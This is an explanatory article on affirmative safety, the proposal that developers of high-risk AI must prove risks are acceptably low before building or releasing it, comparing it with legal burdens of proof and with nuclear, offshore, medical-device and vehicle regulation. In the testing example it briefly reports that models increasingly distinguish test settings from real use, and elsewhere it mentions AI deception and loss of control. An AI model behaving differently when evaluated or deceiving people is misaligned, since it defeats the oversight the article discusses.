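# Affirmative safety: requiring developers of high-risk AI to show safety before they proceed

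## What it means to require proof of safety first

Affirmative safety is a principle for governing artificial intelligence under which a company must show that the risks of a sufficiently powerful AI system are acceptably low before building or releasing it. The idea took shape in 2023 and 2024, and its advocates borrow from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where regulators already expect this of manufacturers and operators. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, want developers of high-risk AI to present "a proactive case that their activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds", rather than settle for "a mere absence of clear evidence of danger". A company could lack such evidence because it never looked for any.

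Some opponents of the principle prefer duties that grow with a system's estimated risk. Others would let new technology go ahead by default and deal with harms as they appear. Still others think affirmative safety is too weak and would ban advanced AI until someone can show that it is safe. Each position implies a view about who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, able to write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. Wasil and colleagues focus on such models, particularly any that would make biological weapons easier to acquire, enable powerful cyberattacks or escape human control. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might word a dangerous request in hundreds of different ways, or see whether the model can break into a piece of software. Training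 compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. It is a rough measure of capability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to evaluate.

A risk threshold is the level of risk above which a regulator will not accept an activity. Wasil and colleagues give the example of American nuclear reactors, whose designers must show that they expect damage to the reactor core less than once in 10,000 years. They propose that regulators set a comparable threshold for each category of danger from AI. They contrast this with the AI risk framework of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk.

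### Burden of proof, for readers who are not lawyers

The phrase "burden of proof" comes from the courts, where a judge has to decide even when the facts stay unclear. The philosopher Lewis Ross points out in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that a court can't answer "maybe" when it must decide whether to imprison the accused or remove a child from the family. Courts therefore need a rule for doubtful cases. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes the burden of proof as a way to manage uncertainty, because it fixes in advance which side bears the consequences when a fact is not established.

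Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties. The burden of production is the duty to produce evidence. Prakken and Sartor's *A logical analysis of burdens of proof* defines the burden of persuasion as the one that determines who loses an issue if the evidence is balanced. A party can fully meet the burden of production, with many documents and expert witnesses, and still lose on the burden of persuasion.

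When the evidence is close, who bears the burden of persuasion can decide the case. Brian Schaffer was a student with learning disabilities, and the public school district in Montgomery County, Maryland, offered him a place in either of two middle schools. His parents thought he needed smaller classes and more intensive help, so they enrolled him in a private school and asked the district to pay. An administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents carried the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents.

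The U.S. Supreme Court settled the argument in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), putting the burden of proof back on the parents because they were the party seeking relief. The Court considered the parents' best point to be that it is unfair to make someone prove facts that only the opponent knows. It answered that the statute already gave parents the right to see the school's records and get an independent evaluation of their child.

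Much of the case for putting the burden of proof on AI developers rests on an argument that failed for the Schaffers, that the burden should fall on the side that knows more. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) surveys a range of proposals for shifting the burden onto AI providers and finds that they all rely on this reasoning, because providers know more about their models than regulators do. The Court's answer to the Schaffers applies here only to the extent that a regulator can see what the developer sees. A regulator with full access to a company's models and test records is in roughly the Schaffers' position, while one that must rely on published summaries is much worse off.

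The standard of proof is separate from the two burdens and sets how strong the evidence must be. Most civil cases require a claim to be more likely true than not, while criminal cases require the prosecution to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Ross explains the difference by the harm that mistakes cause. A court can convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one, and a stricter standard makes the first error rarer and the second more common. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer.

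Blackstone's ratio implies a minimum probability of guilt for conviction. If the probability of guilt is *p* and a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, convicting has an expected harm of 10 × (1 − *p*) and acquitting has an expected harm of *p*. Convicting is therefore better only when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Ross reports that formal models of this kind produce a threshold of roughly 90 per cent, close to the figure some people give when they try to quantify reasonable doubt.

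The same calculation applies to AI, where the two errors are releasing a dangerous system and holding back a safe one. If the first is *R* times as bad as the second, release makes sense only when confidence in the system's safety is above *R*/(*R* + 1). That threshold is 50 per cent when the errors are equally bad and 99 per cent when *R* is 99. Much of the disagreement over affirmative safety can be read as a disagreement about *R*. People who worry about catastrophe put it very high, while those who worry about lost medicines and growth put it much lower.

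The standard of proof is easily confused with the risk threshold. The threshold sets how much danger is acceptable, and the standard sets how sure the judge must be that the danger is below that level. Wasil and colleagues give illustrative numbers for thresholds but not for how sure the judge must be. A law with a very strict threshold could still be easy to satisfy if its standard of proof were lax.

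Affirmative safety requires proof short of certainty. Any threshold above zero allows some risk, and a rule that demanded certainty would amount to a permanent ban. Ross traces the language of reasonable doubt to similar reasoning in philosophical discussions between the 1600s and the 1800s, in which writers worried that hardly anything could be shown with absolute certainty and concluded that everyday matters called for a more modest test. Some researchers hope for mathematical guarantees about AI systems. Wasil and colleagues count these among the kinds of evidence a developer might one day offer, but they found few examples for frontier models.

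### Four questions to ask of any rule

Any rule about proof, in court or elsewhere, has to specify who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be, who judges it, and what happens by default when the evidence is missing or inconclusive.

| Regime | Who produces the evidence | How strong it must be | Who judges it | The default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | The prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt | Judge or jury | Acquittal |
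| Ordinary civil claim | Usually the claimant | More likely than not | The court | The claim fails |
| Affirmative safety, as Wasil and colleagues propose it | The developer | Enough to show risk below a regulator's threshold, with no stated level of confidence | The regulator | Development or release waits |

A regime can be strict on one of these questions and loose on another, and some proposals split a single question between several parties. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the provider responsible for supplying evidence about the model's capabilities and known limitations. The deployer, which might be a hospital or a bank, has to justify using the model in its own setting, and a designated assessor examines whether the evidence supports that use. The same work recommends fixing the standard of evidence before testing begins,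 where feasible. A company that sets the standard after seeing its results will be tempted to choose one that those results already meet.

Who judges the safety evidence matters at least as much as who produces it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places the duty to demonstrate safety on developers and adds that governments will need the capacity to evaluate developers' claims, for instance through public AI safety institutes. Without that capacity, a regulator could not check a developer's safety case, and the developer would in effect judge itself.

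The default gets less attention than the other three, perhaps because it only shows when something is missing. In the simplest case, nobody introduces any evidence, and *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains that the party with the burden then loses, whether plaintiff or defendant. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) contrasts the defaults in aviation and AI. Under DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, an approval lapses by default and anyone who wants to keep relying on it has to argue that it still holds, whereas an AI deployment counts as valid until something goes wrong. The paper recommends the aviation default for high-stakes AI systems.

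### One model under two rules

To see how the default works, suppose a regulator will allow a model only if it gives usable help with a biological weapon in no more than one of every 100,000 serious attempts to get it. A developer makes 3,000 such attempts during testing and gets no usable help.

A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* independent trials without a failure, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Here that bound is one in 1,000, a hundred times higher than the regulator's threshold. To meet the threshold through testing alone, the developer would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure.

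Even that figure assumes that the attempts in the test resemble the attempts people will make afterwards. There is reason to doubt that assumption, because *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. The developer and the regulator in the example both know this, and they agree that the model passed every test and that the tests are incomplete.

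If the regulator has to prove harm in this case, it must show that the failure rate is above one in 100,000. It has only 3,000 clean results and a suspicion, which are not enough, so the release goes ahead. Under affirmative safety, with the same model, test results and doubts, the developer must show that the rate is below one in 100,000. It can show only that the rate is below one in 1,000, so the release waits.

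The two rules also give developers different incentives to test, long before any decision. If the regulator must prove harm, a developer that tests less is less likely to find problems and faces no penalty for testing too little. A developer that must show safety can't release its system without thorough testing.

The stricter the standard of proof, the more often the default decides a case. Under a more-likely-than-not standard, the burden of persuasion matters only at an exact tie, and the U.S. Supreme Court fairly remarked in the Schaffer case that very few cases will be evenly balanced. But suppose that each rule requires 95 per cent confidence from whoever carries the burden. Affirmative safety then permits a release only if the judge is at least 95 per cent sure that the system is safe enough, while a proof-of-harm rule blocks it only if the judge is at most 5 per cent sure. The default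 settles every case in between, and a new and poorly understood technology is likely to produce a great many of them.

Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after their own testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Under affirmative safety, a developer could have offered the same safeguards as part of its evidence, since they affect how large the remaining risk is. But the safeguards would have had to satisfy a regulator before the release.

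The hypothetical model may be harmless, in which case requiring proof first keeps a useful product from the public for no gain. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. Affirmative safety does not remove the dilemma, but it makes the developer bear the consequences of missing evidence, and the developer is usually the party best placed to gather more.

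### Building, using and releasing

A rule could require evidence of safety before a developer trains a model, uses it internally, or releases it. Developers often use a model inside the company, where it may write code or run experiments, before they offer it to customers. Wasil and colleagues apply their principle to both development and deployment, but they do not treat internal use as a separate step. Internal use deserves separate attention because some dangers are present before release. Thieves can steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained system, as soon as those weights exist, and a model with access to its developer's computers can do damage there.

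The evidence a developer can offer also changes from step to step. Before training, it has no model to evaluate, so its case has to rest on evidence such as the planned training compute, the behaviour of smaller predecessors and the security of its buildings and networks. Once the model is in internal use, it can be tested directly, but only by the company's staff and people they let in. A limited release to selected customers adds evidence from real users. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that an affirmative safety regime could encourage phased releases, which would let overseers examine a system before it is widely available.

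## Affirmative safety, safety cases, licensing and premarket approval compared

Writers on AI policy often mention affirmative safety alongside safety cases, licensing and premarket approval, but the four are different. Affirmative safety is the principle that the developer bears the burden of proving that a system is safe. A safety case is a developer's argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A licence is official permission for a person or company to carry out an activity, while premarket approval is an official decision about a single product. For example, a pharmacist needs a licence to dispense medicines, and each new medicine needs its own approval.

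A company can write a safety case without needing a regulator to accept it. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe aerospace and self-driving car companies that use safety cases to make their own decisions, manage risk and win customers' trust. They also suggest that a government could require AI developers to submit safety cases without giving the regulator power to block a release, so a weak safety case would not stop one.

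A government can also grant a licence without asking for any proof of safety. An angler in England, for example, gets a rod licence by paying a fee. A similar licence for AI developers would let the government know who was training large models, but would place no real burden of proof on the developers.

Affirmative safety can also exist without official approval. A law could forbid release unless the developer has good evidence of safety, and leave inspectors or courts to check that evidence later. EU product law is similar for many goods, whose makers assess their own compliance before sale.

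### What goes into a safety case

British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following specific design rules. Buhl and colleagues explain that accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led critics to complain that such rules did not push companies to assess the safety of their systems as a whole.

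Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their sketch for a frontier model, the objective is to keep the system's yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, and the evidence includes test results and reports from outside experts who tried to misuse the model. The scope specifies the model, who may use it, and how far it may improve after release before the developer has to write a new case.

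Testing alone cannot establish that objective, because a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event, by the rule of thumb used earlier for a test with no failures. The developer therefore has to rely mostly on the argument that connects a modest number of tests to a very small probability.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sets out six steps for building a safety case. First, the developer describes everything it wants to deploy, including the model, monitoring software and human reviewers. Second, it replaces the vague claim that the system won't cause a catastrophe with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. Third, it justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that customers who can retrain the model will keep to the terms of service. Fourth, it divides the system into smaller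 parts. Fifth, it estimates the risk that any part could cause one of the outcomes alone, and sixth, the risk that several parts could do so together. The last step is necessary because a developer may be running millions of copies of a model.

They also sort the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds: it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, restrictions prevent it from causing one, it reliably behaves as intended, or trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in that order as models improve. Arguments that a system is too weak are the most practical, but they fail for a model that could automate half of all cognitive work, because it would probably have some dangerous abilities.

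One weakness of a safety case is that its author wants the system to be approved. After investigating the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would direct attention to how a system might fail. Clymer and colleagues adapt the idea by proposing that independent experts write a case against the system, and that the regulator read it alongside the safety case before deciding.

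Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them. This counts against the proposal, though perhaps not heavily, because a defence ministry has engineers who can challenge a supplier, while a new AI regulator might have few.

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize the timing of AI safety cases. In established practice, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system is retired. In most AI safety cases, the developer argues after building the model that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one step. They would expect an AI developer to record,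 for example, whether it changed the training data to limit what the model knows about weapons.

They also find gaps in how AI researchers build their arguments. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why that evidence is enough. A reader of such a document can check that the tests took place but can't tell whether they support the claim.

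The criticism about timing supports placing the burden of proof early. If a developer first has to justify a model at release, it has already spent heavily on building it and has a strong incentive to write a document that defends it. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics argue that safety cases create false confidence because an adequate one is very hard to write and just as hard to review.

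### Nuclear reactors

In the United States, a company can't operate a nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The legal standard, as quoted in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". Congress left "adequate protection" undefined in 1954 and expected the regulator to define it. The NRC now presumes that a plant complying with its regulations has adequate protection, so in practice much of the applicant's work is to prove compliance.

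For about two decades, regulators licensed reactors without being able to calculate the risk they were accepting. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* dates the first method for calculating it to a 1975 study. Before then, engineers made pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents and required several independent layers of protection. Affirmative safety can evidently work without a numerical threshold, although nobody could say at the time how safe the licensed reactors were.

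The NRC adopted numerical safety goals in 1986, and people often misread one of them as an absolute limit on risk. Under that goal, an average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all the other accidents that Americans generally face. A parallel goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer to 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes. Wasil and colleagues present the 0.1 per cent figure as an absolute limit in their main text but correct this in a footnote.

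If a person's chance of dying in all other kinds of accident combined is one in 2,000 a year, the goal allows the reactor to add a risk of one in two million. Reading 0.1 per cent as an absolute probability would allow one in 1,000, which is 2,000 times as much.

Neither goal is binding in individual licensing decisions. In 1990 the Commission told its staff to use the goals generically and "not to make specific licensing decisions", and said that adequate protection should be determined case by case. Later NRC instructions repeated that the goals were "not limits". The core-damage figure is not binding either, although Wasil and colleagues treat it as a requirement for reactor designs. The Commission called it a "very useful" benchmark for judging regulations and said that staff should not impose it as a requirement.

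The Commission's reason was that the uncertainties in the calculations were still too large. Binding numerical thresholds for AI would therefore hold a young industry to a stricter standard than the NRC was willing to set for reactors in 1990, after decades of operating experience. The numbers still affect reactor owners indirectly, because the NRC uses them to judge whether its rules are strict enough.

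The burden also shifts to the NRC once the plant has its licence. To require an improvement beyond adequate protection, the NRC must find that the change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. The agency can still order whatever it considers necessary for adequate protection, for example when it discovers a new hazard.

American nuclear licensing is changing quickly. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes an optional licensing route that the NRC affirmed in March 2026. Applicants on this route propose their own measures of risk and show how their design meets them, so calculated risk will count for more in individual licences. A rule from October 2026 lets companies reuse data from federal demonstration reactors, but they must still identify where the commercial plant differs from the demonstration, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes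 Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

The NRC says it will continue to review every application independently. But Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the agency had lost very senior and experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Such losses can make the agency less able to apply its legal standard, even if the standard stays the same.

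### Offshore oil and gas after Piper Alpha

In July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that operators produce safety cases, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992. An operator has to identify how a major accident could happen, explain how it controls those risks, and submit the case to the regulator. It can't operate the installation until the regulator accepts the case. The regulations therefore combine affirmative safety, a safety case and official permission.

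British safety law requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator may stop only when the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose a new fire wall costs £10 million and would prevent harm worth £8 million. The wall would fail a simple cost-benefit test, but the operator would struggle to argue that its cost is grossly disproportionate and would probably have to build it.

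Feakins and colleagues think that this test could help with AI, where possible harms include human extinction. They note that if the severity is treated as infinite, even a negligible probability makes the risk look infinite. The test does not solve that problem by itself, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. A regulator would first have to put a finite value on the worst outcome, or set a probability below which it would disregard that outcome.

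Unlike detailed rules, the British approach also lets operators choose their safety measures and requires them to justify those choices, so the regulator need not know in advance which measures are best. Buhl and colleagues think this suits frontier AI, where rules would be hard to write and would quickly go out of date, and where a few wealthy companies hold most of the expertise. However, the regulator has to rely on judgement, and enforcement can be inconsistent. Outsiders may not see the full case, and a regulator that depends on companies for its knowledge of safety practices may become too close to them.

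### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may be sold, and what the manufacturer must show depends heavily on the regulatory route. For the riskiest devices, such as replacement heart valves, the manufacturer must apply for premarket approval and provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with results from clinical studies. If the evidence falls short, the device cannot be sold.

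Many moderate-risk devices instead take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. As with full approval, the device cannot go on sale until the FDA agrees. But the manufacturer only has to compare the two devices, not show again that the older one was safe. The older device may have reached the market by the same kind of comparison, in a chain that can go back to products sold before Congress created the modern system in 1976.

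Small losses can build up along such a chain. If each generation is 2 per cent less reliable than the last, and reviewers accept each as equivalent, the device is about 18 per cent less reliable after ten generations. In defence of the route, an older device has often been used in patients for years, which may be better evidence than a small trial of something new. Full approval for every minor change would also be slow and expensive.

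*Certified Safe* (2024) reports that the FDA had approved more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024. Most came through the 510(k) route, so the figure is mainly evidence that the FDA can process many AI products, not that it required direct proof of safety for each one. These devices also have narrow uses, such as flagging a possible stroke on a scan, which makes them much easier to test than a general-purpose model.

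Software changes after approval, so the product in use a year later may not be the one the FDA reviewed. In 2022 Congress let the agency authorise a plan for specified future changes, which the manufacturer can then make without applying again. The limits on later improvement in Buhl and colleagues' sketch would serve a similar purpose for a frontier model.

A similarity test could work for minor updates to an AI model that is already public. It is a poor fit for frontier models because they can do things that older models can't. The comparison would also prove little if the developer had released the older model without showing that it was safe.

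### Automated vehicles

American carmakers have traditionally certified that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, without needing government approval before sale. The federal regulator can investigate afterwards and seek a recall if it finds a defect. The standards mostly cover the physical vehicle, including its brakes and crash protection, and were not written to measure how well software drives.

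Companies developing automated vehicles have partly filled this gap with their own safety cases. Some states also require permits, including California, which requires one before a company may test driverless cars on public roads. A company can therefore hold a state permit and a detailed safety case without any federal finding that its software drives safely.

Britain chose a stricter default in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires government authorisation before a vehicle may legally drive itself. The benchmark is a careful and competent human driver. Like the NRC's 0.1 per cent, it defines acceptable risk by comparison with a risk people already live with. A regulator of frontier AI has no equally obvious comparison, because no existing product or profession does everything a general-purpose model does.

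### Approving frontier models

*Certified Safe* argues that governments should seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI, but prepare for it first. It separates urgent steps from others that should be in place before approval applies to frontier models. The FDA is a natural comparison, and *Certified Safe* cites Carpenter and Ezell's paper *An FDA for AI*.

The comparison with FDA device approval is weakest on intended use. The FDA judges a device for a stated purpose and can check whether the tests match it, but a frontier model may go to millions of people who use it for whatever they like. A regulator could approve a model only for certain customers or with certain safeguards, which would limit the approval roughly as a safety case's scope limits its claims.

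Approval also works better if the regulator can withdraw it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and that regulators revoke the certificate at once if new evidence undermines the case. Revocation can take the model out of use while the developer runs it on its own servers, but if the developer has published the weights, other people have copies that revocation can't recall. The case for strict proof before release is therefore stronger for open models, though open release has benefits that a regulator would have to weigh.

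Premarket approval comes too late for dangers that arise before release, such as the theft of a model's weights. A licence applies to the developer, so a regulator could set conditions on security and internal use before there is any product to approve. A government that required affirmative safety for both development and release would probably need licensing and premarket approval, with each decision based on a safety case.

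| Instrument | Who produces the evidence | How strong it must be | Who judges it | The default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative safety | The developer | Enough to show that risk is below an acceptable level | A regulator, in Wasil and colleagues' proposal | The activity waits |
| Safety case | Usually the developer | Enough to support the objectives stated in the case | Company managers, outside reviewers or a regulator | None of its own; the surrounding law or company policy sets it |
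| Licensing | The applicant | Anything from a completed form to reasonable assurance of adequate protection | The licensing authority | No licence, no activity |
| Premarket approval | The manufacturer | Anything from similarity to an older product to direct evidence of safety | The product regulator | The product stays off the market |

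## The proposals of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 two groups began to demand that AI developers prove their systems safe. One, made up of AI researchers and policy writers, feared that future models would cause a catastrophe. The other campaigned against discrimination, surveillance and the power of large technology companies, and worried about products already on sale. The two groups seem to have arrived at this demand independently.

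### Forerunners

In January 1998 scientists, lawyers and environmental activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a statement of the precautionary principle. They wanted people to act against threats to health or the environment even before science had fully established cause and effect. They also said that whoever proposes an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof.

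Nearly twenty years later the American lawyer Andrew Tutt made a similar proposal for software in "An FDA for Algorithms". He wanted a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until their makers had proved them safe and effective, as drug companies must.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of objections to worrying about advanced AI, makes nearly the same demand as the later proposals. It holds that AI developers must show that their technology is safe when they release it and for as long as it operates, and that safety researchers don't have to show that it is dangerous. It concedes that complete proof is unlikely in some domains and recommends the precautionary principle there. It doesn't specify how much proof would be enough.

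### Wasil's post on model evaluations

On 25 April 2023 Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, published the forum post *Reframing the burden of proof*. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the month before, and interest in testing models for dangerous abilities was growing. Wasil had heard people argue that companies should be free to release a model if ARC Evals, a small testing organisation now called METR, found nothing wrong with it. He thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong people, because a model would count as safe whenever the testers missed something.

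Wasil wanted developers of frontier models to produce evidence of safety and a government or government-approved body to review it. He suggested that the evidence should show a model to be safe beyond reasonable doubt, the standard in criminal trials.

He admitted that nobody yet knew what evidence would be good enough. One possibility was interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, if it ever advanced far enough for developers to follow nearly all of a model's decision-making.

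One reader replied that if nobody can say what a proof of safety looks like, the rule amounts to a ban on AI development. Another agreed with Wasil but preferred the phrase "burden of evidence", because "proof" sounded conclusive. The first objection is serious for a standard as high as "beyond reasonable doubt" and less serious for lower standards.

### The Zero Trust framework

In August 2023 three American organisations jointly released the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (Accountable Tech, 2023). They were Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The framework's three principles are that officials should enforce existing laws now, that lawmakers should adopt clear prohibitions that are easy to apply, and that companies should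 have to prove at every stage of a system's life that it is not harmful.

The three organisations objected to leaving the burden of proof with "under-resourced enforcement agencies or afflicted users". A job applicant whom an automated system wrongly rejected, for example, would then have to find out what went wrong inside software she can't inspect.

Their rule would cover far more than frontier models. Their examples were a tool that looks for early signs of disease, a system that screens job applicants and a large language model, each of which they said would need different tests. A company would have to document the harms it could reasonably foresee and its plans for reducing them, and show that the product works as advertised. Regulators could require more testing before approval, and a public version of the documents would go into a federal database.

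The organisations wanted to ban predictive policing, social scoring, emotion recognition and fully automated hiring and firing, whatever evidence of safety developers offered. They also wanted to bar the dominant cloud computing companies from owning large commercial AI systems, because those companies control the computing power that their rivals need.

They took drug approval as a guide, noting that only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market. But they said they were not necessarily calling for an "FDA for AI", because AI governance has to move faster than drug approval.

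Accountable Tech and its partners distrusted talk of human extinction, and accused company leaders of playing it up to delay accountability for harms that were already happening. But they also argued that if these leaders believe AI could be that dangerous, it makes sense to look at how governments regulate other high-risk products.

Wasil wanted to lift the burden of proof from the evaluators who search models for dangerous abilities, while the three organisations wanted to lift it from victims of harm and the agencies that enforce the law. The two proposals would also require developers to prove different things. A regulator can use existing law and real hiring records to check a hiring tool for discrimination, but there are no records of AI catastrophes to check a frontier model against.

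Wasil's post came first, and neither of the longer papers he later co-wrote on the subject cites the Zero Trust framework. The three organisations drew on civil rights and privacy law, while Wasil drew on the regulation of hazardous industries. This is decent evidence that they worked separately, though people in Washington policy circles could easily have heard of each other's ideas.

### Three texts before the Bletchley summit

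Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the weeks before it, people worried about catastrophic risk published three texts that adopted affirmative safety to different degrees.

Miotti and Wasil, who both worked with the campaign group Control AI, went furthest in *Taking control* (2023). They proposed three tiers based on training compute. Developers of small models could carry on as before, while developers above a "danger threshold" would have to give a regulator affirmative evidence of safety. Above a higher limit, only a single international institution could build models.

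They suggested an upper limit of 10^24 FLOP, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT, but gave no figure for the danger threshold. The duty to prove safety would therefore have applied only to models smaller than ChatGPT, and the largest models of the day would have been banned.

Miotti and Wasil suggested that a developer might, for example, have to give evidence that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, or that bypassing the system's safeguards would cost more than $100,000. At a minimum, they wanted compelling evidence that a system would not deceive people of its own accord. For a numerical limit, they cited the American nuclear safety goal for cancer, which they misread as an absolute risk. They conceded that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety, and called this concerning.

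Before the summit, Miotti and Wasil also wrote that an adequate result would include agreement in principle that developers of very advanced AI must prove it is safe before building or releasing it. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm and said that frontier developers have a responsibility to ensure safety. The countries did not say that a developer must wait if it can't demonstrate safety, so the summit fell short of Miotti and Wasil's standard.

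The Ditchley statement came from a meeting of scientists at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, that October. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, from universities, research institutes and AI policy organisations in China, the West and elsewhere.

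The signatories wanted governments to define red lines, meaning things that no AI system may do, and to require the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses one. Before releasing a system, and also during training for the most advanced models, developers would have to show regulators that it will not cross these lines.

The Chinese version is stronger than the English one. In English, developers "should" demonstrate this "to regulators' satisfaction", while in Chinese they must prove it to obtain the regulators' approval, which is closer to premarket approval. Both versions leave governments to define the red lines.

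Bengio and Russell were blunter in their own remarks. Bengio called on developers to show that their approach is safe before training and deploying a system. Russell added that if they can't, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang also co-wrote a more cautious paper that month, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). It called for the most pressing scrutiny to focus on a small number of very powerful systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. Regulators would get access to these systems before release and test them for dangerous capabilities, so they would still have to find the danger.

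The paper also proposed that governments be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and to pause it if worrying capabilities appeared. But it did not put a general burden of proof on developers. It was described as a "short consensus paper", and its 24 authors, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, may not all have been willing to go as far as the Ditchley statement.

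### Four texts from 2024

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications and information policy, took up the demands of both groups in its report on AI accountability. The chapter *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) begins with the view that developers and others who put AI systems into the world should have to prove that those systems work as claimed and deserve trust. NTIA quoted the Zero Trust framework in support.

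It also covered calls for licensing because of catastrophic risks. OpenAI told the agency that it supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, proposed certification before release that would cover information security and safety culture as well as the model itself. SaferAI, another non-profit, wanted most of the risk assessment to happen before training, since a general-purpose model is expensive to train and can be dangerous during training.

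Others told the agency that licensing would protect large companies from competition. Engine, which represents American start-ups, warned of a "regulatory moat". NTIA concluded that mandatory certification of all AI systems would be impractical, and that the government had to weigh the benefits of proof before release against the need to let new companies enter the market. It described voluntary certification as one option, under which a company could still release its product without proof. The agency accepted that companies should produce the evidence but did not commit to requiring it before release.

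*Affirmative safety* (2024) is the fullest statement of the idea for high-risk AI. Wasil's co-authors included Simeon Campos of SaferAI and Joshua Clymer, who also worked on the six-step method for writing safety cases. The paper offers illustrative limits for eight kinds of risk. They include one in 100,000 for an AI-enabled biological weapon and for a widespread loss of human control, one in 10,000 for a widespread, significant increase in discrimination, and one in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock and for an unprecedented concentration of power. Because it includes discrimination, the list also covers some of the Zero Trust organisations' concerns.

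They didn't say what period these probabilities cover, and the period matters a great deal. If the limit for loss of control is annual, it is a hundred times looser than the one in ten million a year that Buhl and colleagues used in their sketch of a safety case. Yet a loss of control could kill everyone, while their sketch concerned events with at least 1,000 deaths. Someone would have to choose real limits, and people who take the danger equally seriously can propose limits this far apart.

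In May 2024 *Science* published a revised version of the paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. This time they wrote that frontier developers should "carry the burden of proof" and use safety cases to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. They kept the focus on frontier systems and still saw a temporary use for voluntary commitments by companies.

Under the new wording, inconclusive test results would count against the developer. The authors had moved to roughly the position several of them had already taken at Ditchley.

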